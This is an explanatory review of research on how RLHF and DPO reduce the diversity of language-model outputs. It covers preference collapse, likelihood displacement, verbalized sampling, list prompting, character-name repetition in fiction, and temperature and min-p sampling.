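One explanation for the reduced diversity is typicality bias in the preference data, which is raters' preference for familiar text. Other researchers argue that the objective would narrow a model's outputs even without this bias.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, first consider training without a KL penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another, the first earns a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximizes reward gives it every time. The penalty prevents this but biases the trained model toward the reference model's outputs. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer B and the reward model reflects this exactly, but the reference model writes A nine times as often as B. With β = 1, the ideal trained model still writes A 79% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the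 extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model is so lopsided that the minority's preferences practically vanish. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same family doesn't remove the bias.

As evidence that the extreme case is common, they drew random pairs of answers from two models and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is responsible, since each extra token lowers the probability of a text. If so, the finding is less alarming for fiction, because long stories can be common as a group even though each one has a minuscule probability.

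Xiao and colleagues want a model that reflects raters' preferences in proportion, so they treat the reference model's influence as a bias to remove. A reader who wants the base model's range of stories back would want to keep that influence. When Xiao and colleagues replaced most of the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model came closer to the reward model's preferences (a divergence of 1.57 instead of 2.23). But the entropy of its outputs, the paper's own measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

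Slocum and colleagues show how strongly the usual settings favour majority preferences. Reward models convert the share of raters who prefer one answer to another into a difference in reward equal to the logarithm of the odds. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, the odds are 4 to 1. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, training at β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, so the answer that a fifth of raters preferred almost never appears. Under the same conditions, a 55–45 split becomes roughly 88–12.

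Typicality bias amplifies answers that were already likely under the base model, such as the number 7 in West and Potts's experiment, whereas majority amplification favours answers that raters liked, even if the base model rarely gave them. Majority amplification is not always a defect, because it can filter out noise in the ratings. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

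One remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts that developers can set separately, one rewarding spread and the other rewarding closeness to the reference model. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, a model trained with ordinary DPO repeatedly wrote about a Dr. Amelia. The same model trained on the same data with a larger reward for spread used more varied names and family relationships. Only the objective differed, so it must account for part of the narrowing.

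A common explanation for the loss of diversity is that RLHF uses the wrong direction of KL divergence. Reverse KL, used in the objective above, mainly penalizes a model for producing what its target rarely produces, so a model can score fairly well by covering just one of the target's peaks. Forward KL penalizes it for missing peaks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this argument and proposes an approximation to forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast applies when a model is too rigid to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks, and that a flexible model can match the target under either direction. In their account, diversity falls because the target itself, π*, usually has a single peak.

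In their analysis, β, which keeps the model close to the reference model, determines whether common answers with good rewards end up more likely than rare answers with better ones. In one of their examples, the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to give an answer with reward 0.75 as one with reward 1. The ideal model is still more likely to give the common answer when β is above 0.132, and more likely to give the rare one when β is below it. Lowering β to escape the reference model's habits therefore changes which answer is most likely but doesn't widen the range of answers.

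GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that have low probability under the reference model, so that all good answers have equal probability in π*. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. These accounts can be compatible, because reward gaps, a small β and an uneven reference model can all narrow the same distribution.

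A short training run may not reach the collapsed distribution that its objective favors. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on chat prompts with a reward model, then counted distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench. Two standard algorithms lowered the count from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, differences within the margin of error. The modified reward raised it to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. Semantic diversity fell slightly under every method.

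### Where real training departs from the ideal

Another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues departs from the formula in the opposite direction. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave both answers the same reward. Under the formula, the ratio between the two should not have changed. But in all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model settled on a single answer, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. A strong initial preference for 1 could explain part of this, but the formula can't explain a run that settles on 2. Something in the training process removes variety that the ideal solution would keep.

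One possible cause is the network's limited flexibility. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks with only right and wrong answers, where the ideal result keeps the reference model's distribution over the right answers and drops the rest. A real network may have no setting of its weights that produces this distribution exactly. With a weak KL penalty (a small β), training then favours any reachable solution that is almost always right, including a model that repeats one safe answer. The argument is theoretical and gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also implies that a small β reduces diversity in two ways, by sharpening the ideal distribution and by making training more likely to miss it.

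Preference data are also finite. If a dataset contains only one judgment on a pair of stories, the observed split is 100 to 0, even if a larger panel would have split 55 to 45. Fitting that split exactly would require an infinite reward gap, which would reduce the losing story's probability to zero at any finite β. Reward models reduce this error by generalizing across many pairs, and more judgments would reduce it further but wouldn't remove a bias that raters share. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias.

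The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some prompts can change its answers to others. In their experiments on cultural values, Dierking and colleagues kept all questions about work and family out of the training data. The models' default answers to those questions still shifted, and the models became harder to steer towards the opposing view. In both RLHF and DPO, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. Rephrasing a training prompt may therefore fail to recover the original distribution, because training may have narrowed the outputs for the new phrasing too.

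DPO adds its own problem, because its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected answers. The gap can widen while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability then shifts to other answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

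The cause is how a network scores tokens. It represents the text so far as one vector and each token as another, and scores each token by how well its vector aligns with the text's. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between the two token vectors. Whatever the tokens share, including much of their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". The effect is stronger when the network represents the two answers more similarly. It also occurs with full-length answers. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and removing the training pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop.

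Razin and colleagues did not test fiction, but preference pairs for stories could easily meet the condition, since developers often take both answers from the same model. Two stories about Elara and her cold side of the bed would be such a pair. The displaced probability might go to other good stories, which would widen the range, or to text that the base model would hardly ever have written. Either way, where it went would depend on the network's internal geometry and not on the base model's ranking, so no single exponent could reverse the shift.

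## Asking for several answers or for a distribution

If preference optimization has made good answers rare without erasing them, a different request might bring them out. This is one of the easiest remedies to try, since it needs only a chat window. A request for five stories supplies no content, so any new stories must come from the aligned model. Inferring the model's range from them is harder, because writing five stories in one response is a different task from writing one story on five occasions.

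### Four kinds of request

Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of request on three tasks: continuing a poem from its first line, continuing a story from its opening words, and telling a joke on a given topic. They used nine models for the poems and stories and ten for the jokes, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each prompt, they collected 30 texts with each kind of request.

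| Request | What the model has to write | Replies needed for 30 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One text | 30, in separate conversations |
| List | Five texts | 6, in separate conversations |
| Multi-turn | One text, then another, and so on | 30, in one conversation |
| Verbalized sampling | Five texts, each with a probability | 6, in separate conversations |

In the multi-turn version, the follow-up message is "Generate another response to the original input prompt", and the model can see its earlier responses. The verbalized sampling prompt defines the probability as an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the response is "relative to the full distribution". In one variant, the model writes out its reasoning before the list. In another, it produces the lists one after another in a single conversation and labels each text with a "confidence", meaning how typical it is.

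The researchers settled on five texts per reply because longer lists were more varied but lower in quality. They kept the sampler settings the same throughout, although verbalized sampling also works when those settings are changed.

### Why a different request might help

Zhang and colleagues explain the method by proposing that different prompts collapse to different modes, where a mode is the most probable output. They consider an extreme case in which training has collapsed a model to one fixed reply per prompt.

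When asked for a joke, this model always gives the one that is most likely under its base model. When asked for five jokes, it always returns the same list, and a person who picks from the list at random gets each joke a fifth of the time. When asked for jokes with probabilities, it always returns the same jokes and the same probabilities, which a person can then use to sample from the list. If the list contained every possible joke with its probability under the base model, this sampling would reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. If each listed probability were off by at most a small amount ε, each joke's chance of being drawn would be off by no more than that.

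The proof shows what such a reply could encode. It assumes that the collapsed model's reply accurately reproduces the base model's probabilities, which is the point in dispute. The paper acknowledges this assumption and cites a test on US states as support.

The writing experiments also differ from the proof in that they ignore the stated probabilities and give all 30 texts equal weight in the diversity score. In these experiments, verbalized sampling is a list request with an extra instruction, and its theoretical advantage over a plain list doesn't affect the result. If verbalized sampling still does better, the extra instruction must be changing which texts the model writes.

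### How much variety each request produced

The scores below are semantic diversity multiplied by 100 and averaged over the models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Direct, with reasoning first | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| Multi-turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Verbalized sampling, with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |
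| Verbalized sampling, multi-turn | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from asking for a list. The plain list accounts for 89% of verbalized sampling's gain over direct requests on jokes, 66% on poems and 59% on stories. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a joke about cars five separate times, they got the same pun about a fork in the road every time. The share is probably highest for jokes because a model that has just written that pun in a list is likely to write a different one next. It may be lower for poems because two poems in a list can differ in every line and still share their mood and imagery.

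For stories and jokes, verbalized sampling scored higher than plain lists on every model, but for poems, plain lists did slightly better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

Human raters gave a somewhat different picture. They judged pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and model | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
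| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, Qwen3-235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list again accounts for nearly all of the gain. For stories, raters saw almost no benefit from a plain list, although it accounts for more than half of the improvement in embedding scores. The raters compared plots, while embeddings also reflect setting and vocabulary, which may explain the difference. This evidence favours verbalized sampling for fiction, but it is limited. Each task had ten topics, one model and 30 pairs per method, and one person rated most of the pairs.

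Quality changed little on average. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, verbalized sampling scored 61.0 against 61.9 for direct requests on poems, 56.5 against 59.3 on stories and 82.8 against 84.0 on jokes. Scores for individual models changed more. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1's score on poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, while that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the judge, rose from 60.6 to 69.7. If the judge gives unusual text lower scores, as language-model judges seem to, these results understate the quality of the more varied texts.

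Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models gain more, with improvements 1.5 to 2 times those of smaller ones. But the evidence is limited to poems and to two pairs of models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). With the standard prompt, the larger models gained an average of 9.6 points on poems and the smaller ones 6.4. The difference came entirely from the Gemini pair, since GPT-4.1 gained less than GPT-4.1-mini (4.6 against 6.4). The paper's tables for the other tasks show no such trend. On stories, GPT-4.1 gained 10.2 points and GPT-4.1-mini 10.4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 11.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.4. On jokes, the larger model gained less in both pairs.

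### A list is not a sample

The more often independent samples from a distribution repeat each other, the narrower the distribution is. The items in a list are not independent, because the model writes each one based on the earlier ones and usually avoids repeating them. Aligned models avoided repeats in this way in West and Potts's runs of ten random numbers. Five different stories in one reply therefore show only that the model can write those five. To measure its range, one has to ask again and check whether the next five are new.

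The diversity scores for lists are poor at detecting when a model repeats the same list. Suppose a model returns the same five jokes in all six replies. The thirty texts form 435 pairs, of which only 75 are identical and 360 contain two different jokes. If any two different jokes are equally far apart, this model scores 83% as high as one that told thirty different jokes, although it told only a sixth as many. The Vendi score would separate the two models clearly, at 5 against 30 if different jokes had nothing in common. Six copies of one list would even produce the observed score of 58.8 for jokes if two different jokes on a topic were 71 points apart on average. Zhang and colleagues do not report diversity within lists and between lists separately, so their scores can't show how much the lists repeated each other.

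Lists did repeat in one of their side experiments. They asked models to roll a six-sided die 600 times, with five rolls per reply in the list and verbalized conditions. When asked for one roll at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 4 about half the time and never returned 1. With plain lists, its totals were much more even, but four of the faces came up exactly 120 times each, another came up 117 times and the last came up three times. There were 120 lists, so the obvious explanation is that the totals evened out because nearly every list contained the same five faces, once each. Five rolls of a real die are all different only 9% of the time.

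Verbalized sampling did better here, with each face coming up between 70 and 120 times. Averaged across models, the KL divergence between the rolls and a fair die was 0.027, compared with 0.058 for lists and 0.926 for direct requests.

The router study by Liu and colleagues offers better evidence about repeated lists because its coverage measure does not count repeated answers. The researchers added "List all the possible answers you can think of" to open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. They sent each prompt repeatedly until they had 50 answers, then used a trained classifier to determine which were distinct.

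| Model | Answers per reply | Distinct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 27.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 5.9 | 42.6 |

These averages give a rough estimate of how much each new list adds. If the first reply from GPT-5.4 contains about seven different answers, then about 20 of the remaining 43 are new, or nearly half. For the large Llama model, about one in ten is new. The tiny OLMo model keeps producing new answers, but their quality is among the worst. How well one list represents a model's wider range therefore depends heavily on the model, and for some models the first list contains nearly every answer this request can produce.

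Asking for a list still produced more distinct answers than asking for a single answer. For a model picked at random from the study's 18 open models, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, asking for two gave 18.3 and asking for all gave 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 4.5 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Quality also declined from the top of a list to the bottom, and on a second set of prompts the listed answers were only about a third as long as single ones. This is a serious drawback for fiction, where a list of all possible stories can easily become a list of summaries.

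Another way around the problem is to take only one item from each list. Zhang and colleagues did this when they had models play people being asked to donate to a children's charity. At each turn, the model proposed several replies and a program picked one to continue the conversation. They compared the final donations with those of real participants by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which was 0.39 for direct requests, 0.29 for lists and 0.20 to 0.25 for verbalized sampling. So the extra variety also appears across separate conversations, at least when a program supplies some of the randomness. Predictions for individual participants barely improved.

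### What the probabilities contribute

The stated probabilities in the list of coffee jokes that opens the verbalized sampling paper don't describe the model's own behaviour. Direct requests produced only the joke about the mugged coffee, which the list leaves out. In the list, a joke about a latte in therapy has a probability of 0.15 and four others have probabilities between 0.06 and 0.12, which leaves more than half of the total for jokes it doesn't mention. These numbers might reflect how common the jokes are in the training text, or they might just be plausible numbers.

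A prompt can also ask for responses whose probability is below some threshold, which raises similar doubts. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.001, and lower ones generally gave more varied poems, stories and jokes. The threshold therefore works as a control, but it can't work literally. Practically any text of a few hundred tokens, including the story about Elara, already has a probability far below 0.001, so a model that applied the threshold literally would not have to change anything. More likely, the small number acts as a request to be unusual.

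The control was less reliable on questions with short factual answers, where a literal reading makes more sense. GPT-4.1 covered the most correct answers with a limit near 0.1, and limits below 0.01 often produced empty replies.

The researchers also tried seven definitions of the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and the perplexity of the text. All seven produced more varied poems than the baselines did, and none was significantly better than the rest overall. A model is unlikely to calculate its own perplexity correctly while writing a list of poems, so the benefit probably comes from the suggestion that the answers should represent a whole distribution rather than from the accuracy of the figures.

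Liu and colleagues tested whether the probabilities are needed. They compared a request for all possible answers with the same request plus a probability for each answer. They tried the instruction both after the user's question and in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The system prompt is the placement suggested in the original paper on verbalized sampling. The table gives diversity coverage, in percent, after 200 answers to each of a set of curated open-ended prompts.

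| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, after the question | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| All answers with probabilities, after the question | 23.8 | 19.6 |
| All answers, in the system prompt | 24.6 | 16.9 |
| All answers with probabilities, in the system prompt | 25.5 | 17.5 |

Asking for probabilities helped slightly when the instruction was in the system prompt but lowered scores when it came after the question, where the plain request for all answers scored best for both models. For GPT-4o, the instruction's position mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling performs about as well as their simpler request, or worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

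This contradicts the earlier results less directly than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues used a list of exactly five as their baseline, whereas a request for "all the possible answers" already encourages the model to go beyond the obvious ones. Semantic diversity and diversity coverage also measure different things. Many of the curated prompts call for short answers, such as a title for a memoir, and the human ratings suggest that the probabilities help most with stories. Still, the comparison undermines the idea that a stated distribution gives special access to the base model's knowledge, because an open-ended request for a list worked as well for these two models.

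### Naming a US state

The strongest evidence that the distribution survives preference optimization comes from asking a model to name a US state. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to do this 500 times, and it answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio once. They then asked it for all possible answers with their probabilities and averaged those probabilities over ten replies. For comparison, they counted how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a collection of roughly 900 million web documents, which they used as a stand-in for the model's undisclosed training data.

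The stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.12 from the web counts, and GPT-4.1's had a divergence of 0.13. The direct answers had divergences of 16.2 and 14.9, mostly because many states never came up. A better comparison is equal weight for all fifty states, which has a divergence of 0.44. The stated probabilities are closer to the web counts than that because they give New York and California more weight than Wyoming and the Dakotas.

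The model therefore retains information that doesn't show in its direct answers, but this information may not be the base model's distribution of answers. The web counts include every use of a name, and New York and Washington, both in the top three, are also the names of cities. The experiment didn't include a base model, which might well answer in different proportions when asked to name a state. Zhang and colleagues call the web counts a proxy and the experiment a proof of concept.

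The match could also come from ordinary knowledge. A person who always says "California" when asked for a state could still rank the states by population or fame and give each a rough percentage, without being able to sample from that distribution. In this experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet likewise describes a broad distribution but then gives the same answer almost every time. In the terms used for other kinds of text, the model has kept its knowledge of the distribution, but its default frequencies have collapsed.

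For US states, a program can close the gap by sampling from the model's list, so the technique is useful whatever the explanation. Success with states, however, is weak evidence that the probabilities a model assigns to stories are meaningful. People often write about California and its size, but there is no body of facts about how often a story that begins "Without a goodbye" concerns a friend who moves to Patagonia. A model that assigns this story a probability of 0.1 therefore has little general knowledge to draw on.

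Verbalized sampling's advantage over plain lists shrank when the researchers scored the answers that models gave instead of the models' stated probabilities. They used 40 questions of the same type and collected 100 answers to each, in lists of 20. Direct requests covered 10% of the correct answers, plain lists 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. The average KL divergence from the web counts was 14.4, 4.3 and 3.5 respectively.

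The evidence that verbalized sampling recovers the base model's diversity is also limited. With this method, one Tulu model kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity score on poems after preference optimization, but a model could reach the same score with different poems. No one has yet compared the recovered texts with the base model's own in these experiments. Aligned models also see many requests for several ideas during post-training, so some of their skill at writing varied lists may come from that training. The texts count as suppressed whatever their source, but variety learned in post-training would not be evidence that the base model's distribution survives.

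### What replaces a favourite name

Character names make it possible to see what comes back when a model stops giving its favourite answer. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. Their main measure is the probability that two characters, drawn at random from all of a model's stories, have the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, this probability is

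Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1).

It averaged 7.3% with a plain request. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most frequent names in all four languages. The measure can be split into a part from names that make up at least 2% of a model's characters by default and a part from all other names. Comparing the two parts shows whether a remedy has removed the repetition or moved it to other names.

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Forbidding each model from using its own 20 most frequent names reduced the contribution of known favourites from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the contribution of other names rose to 1.4%, the highest of any method in the study. Google's Gemma model began using the name Hemlock, which appeared 44 times. Llama 3.3, which rarely names its characters, named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine when given its list of forbidden names.

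This is roughly what we would expect if training had sharpened the distribution without removing the less likely answers. In the earlier example of four coffee jokes with an exponent of 6.7, banning the most common joke would give the next one 94% of the remaining probability. The real models were less extreme, since the most frequent name fell from more than a fifth of all characters to 8%.

The replacements, however, were often not real names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues checked them against civil registries and found that the share of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. A ban makes a model's names more varied partly by pushing it to invent them, so the added variety does not come only from ordinary names that training had suppressed.

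Verbalized sampling caused less of this. The researchers had a model write a story with placeholders for the names and then propose five sets of names with probabilities, from which a program drew one. This reduced the probability of a shared name by 89% on average, and 43% of the English names were real. Placeholders alone can't explain the result, because when models filled them with a single set of names, Elara remained the most frequent name in 8 of 19 models. The study did not test five sets without probabilities, so it can't separate the effect of giving probabilities from the effect of proposing several sets.

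This experiment avoids the main weakness of the diversity scores for lists, because only one set from each reply is used in a story. If a model had proposed the same five sets every time, with two names in each, two random characters would have shared a name about 10% of the time, more often than with a plain request. They shared one near 1% of the time, so the proposals must have changed from story to story. The different languages and plots probably contributed to this variation.

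A stricter version, which also rejects names that have become frequent in the model's earlier stories, reduced the average to 0.4%. Part of that improvement comes from surnames. About 40% of the names in the verbalized versions had more than one part, against 3% to 5% by default, and the measure counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When the researchers counted only first names, the stricter version's figure was 1.0%. Kaelen had become newly common, along with other names typical of fantasy novels, such as Elowen and Eira. Even under the stricter version, none of the most frequent English names was among the hundred most popular in the US registry.

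The stories had new names but not new plots. In a milder version of the same method, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013. Plots can also change without new names, as in Zhang and colleagues' examples of successful verbalized sampling. For a story that begins "Are there children?", the model produced three quite different plots, about a newly awakened artificial intelligence, a message on the wall of an abandoned subway station, and a drone operator who finds children at his target. The man who reads the message is called Kaelen, and the drone operator's commander is called Thorne.

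## Raising the temperature and changing the sampler

A model chooses each token by a random draw, and anyone who runs the model can change how that draw works. Doing so adds no content and leaves the weights unchanged, so if the model then writes good stories that it hardly ever wrote before, those stories had been suppressed. Failures are harder to interpret because samplers adjust one token at a time, while the variety readers want is across whole stories. A setting can fail for that reason alone.

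### What temperature does to one choice

A sampler with temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), summed over every token j in the vocabulary.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and higher ones even out the probabilities until, at extreme settings, every token in the vocabulary has nearly the same chance.

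Suppose an aligned model begins a story one way 99% of the time and another way 1% of the time. A temperature of 1.5 reduces the odds from 99 to 1 to about 21 to 1 (99^(2/3)), so the rarer opening rises to only about 4.5%, or about once in twenty stories.

Now suppose that the remaining 1% is divided equally among 10,000 tokens that make no sense at that point, so each has a probability of one in a million. At the same temperature of 1.5, their combined probability rises to about half. A temperature that barely raises the probability of one sensible alternative can therefore produce nonsense about half the time, because the increases across so many nonsensical tokens add up.

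*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which a model has to continue a sentence that defines a rainbow by the "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something. At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%, "sunlight" has 1.3%, and all tokens outside the top six share about 0.1%. At a temperature of 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, "sunlight" rises to 8.1%, and the tokens outside the top six share about 46%.

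### Flattening tokens and flattening stories

Even without nonsense tokens, raising the temperature would not flatten a distribution over stories in the way the formula suggests. Suppose a model starts with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. A has only one possible ending, and B has ten equally likely ones. The table compares applying a temperature of 2 to each token with applying it to complete stories.

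| | Original | Token by token | Whole stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| Opening B | 10% | 25% | 51% |
| Each ending of B | 1% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In this example, token A has probability 0.9 and leads to one story, while token B has probability 0.1 and leads to ten stories with probability 0.01 each. If the temperature is applied to tokens, the square roots are 0.95 for A and 0.32 for B, so A is chosen three times out of four. If it is applied to whole stories, A's story still gets 0.95, but B's ten stories get 0.1 each, for a total of 1, so B is slightly more likely.

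The token sampler misses this because it chooses the opening without accounting for what could follow. To match the result, it would have to multiply each opening's weight by the sum of q^(1/T) over all its endings, where q is the probability of an ending given that opening. This factor is 1 for A and 3.2 for B. For a real story, the sum would run over every possible continuation, so ordinary samplers leave it out and give too little probability to openings that lead to many different stories.

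This matters because typicality bias, in the ideal case, sharpens the distribution over whole answers. A sharpening exponent of 2 would turn a base model that divided its stories 49 to 51 between A and B into the 90-to-10 model in the table. A token temperature of 2 would then raise B's share only to 25%, about half its original share, even though the original distribution could in principle be fully recovered.

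### How many branches are left

A sampler's effect also depends on how many plausible tokens the model leaves it to choose from. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor. If H is the entropy of a model's distribution over texts of N tokens, then

branching factor = exp(H / N).

A model that always sampled evenly from five tokens would have a branching factor of 5, and a model with only one possible token at each step would have a branching factor of 1.

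Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt from base and aligned Llama models, on tasks that included story writing, news writing and exam questions. The aligned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower. At the start of some outputs, the branching factor was about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95.5% and 4.5% has a branching factor of 1.2, so raising the temperature to 1.5 would add very little variety at such a point.

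However, the branching factor counts wordings, and the same plot can be worded in many ways. A factor of 1.2 over 300 tokens gives 1.2³⁰⁰, or more than 10²³, equally likely texts, and all of them could be about Elara and her cold side of the bed. A sampler may therefore vary details such as the bookmark and the coffee mug many times over while barely changing the story.

Yang and colleagues argue that low branching explains why sampler settings matter little for aligned models. They tested this on science and mathematics questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and no longer removing unlikely tokens. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the large Llama 3 base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its aligned version. The paper reports a typical relative drop below 10% for aligned models, yet its results include an aligned 8-billion-parameter Llama that fell from 63.0% to 50.5%,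 a fifth of its score. The test also measures how much random sampling lowers a model's accuracy, which need not match how much its stories vary.

Another of their experiments suggests that the narrowness depends on context. The branching factor usually declines as a text gets longer, because the model conditions on more of its own writing. When the researchers replaced that writing with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and aligned models, then declined again as the models generated more text. An aligned model can still spread its probability widely after unexpected text, though a wide spread after random tokens may only mean that the model can't predict what follows them.

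### The nudging experiment

The same researchers suspected that alignment narrows a model's output mostly by teaching it to begin in a certain style, for instance with "Sure", and that the base model is already predictable after such an opening. They tested this by having the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model answer general instructions and exam questions. Whenever the base model's top token had a low probability, a much smaller aligned model supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly.

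The procedure may cause part of the drop, because it intervenes where the base model is least certain. But the result fits the idea that the base model can itself produce text with little variety, and that a few words are enough to make it do so.

Even if alignment only chooses among paths the base model already had, this experiment doesn't show that the other paths can be recovered, because Yang and colleagues only narrowed a broad model and didn't test the reverse. A base model contains the aligned model's habits, much as it contains everything else in its training text. The aligned model may no longer contain the base model's habits, since training changed the weights in between.

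### Removing unlikely tokens

Most samplers deal with nonsense by discarding unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, keeps token i only if

p(i) ≥ m × p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest token and m is a fixed fraction, usually between 0.05 and 0.1. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

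Min-p adjusts its cutoff to how confident the model is. In the rainbow sentence at a temperature of 3, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p still allows "water", "moisture" and many less likely tokens. The model is less confident about how to continue a fantasy scene that breaks off after "The battle that ensued", and there min-p keeps at least the top six continuations.

Both methods only delete options, so neither creates variety. They can help only by making higher temperatures usable, and they may delete the alternatives one hoped to recover. When the sampler applies temperature first, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, min-p keeps a token if its original probability is at least m^T times that of the top token. With m = 0.1 and a temperature of 2, the threshold is one hundredth of the top token's probability. The story opening with odds of 99 to 1 against it is just above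 the threshold and then appears about 9% of the time, while an opening with odds of 200 to 1 against it never appears.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of creative writing. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo compared texts a small open model wrote using min-p with texts the same model wrote under ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. The min-p texts won 52.0% of comparisons at a temperature of 1 and 56.5% at 1.5. But texts sampled at 1.5 without min-p already won 53.2%. The judge also compared single texts, so the test doesn't measure diversity.

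In their study with human readers, Llama 3 70B answered the prompt "Write me a creative story?", and 54 participants rated sets of three outputs from 1 to 10 for quality and for how different the three were. The ratings below are for the more permissive settings (p = 0.9 and m = 0.05), with quality first and diversity second.

| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96, 7.66 | 7.67, 7.04 | 8.02, 7.74 |
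| 2 | 7.85, 7.57 | 7.75, 7.66 | 7.98, 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83, 7.43 | 7.11, 7.49 | 7.57, 7.66 |

The original paper did not include the scores for ordinary sampling, which were a third of the data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found them in the files that the min-p team had published. They compared min-p with each of the other two samplers at each temperature, for quality and for diversity. Five of the twelve comparisons favoured min-p before correction for the number of tests, and one did afterwards (quality against ordinary sampling at temperature 3). In the written comments, more participants preferred ordinary sampling than preferred min-p.

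Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores and ran a second human study with complete stories, a different rubric and a different implementation, which they say reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed that study too and found that min-p led only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others, so a reader who wanted the best or most varied stories would gain nothing from min-p. They also found that, in the automated writing test, Nguyen's team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for ordinary sampling. They tentatively conclude that all samplers perform about equally well after equal tuning.

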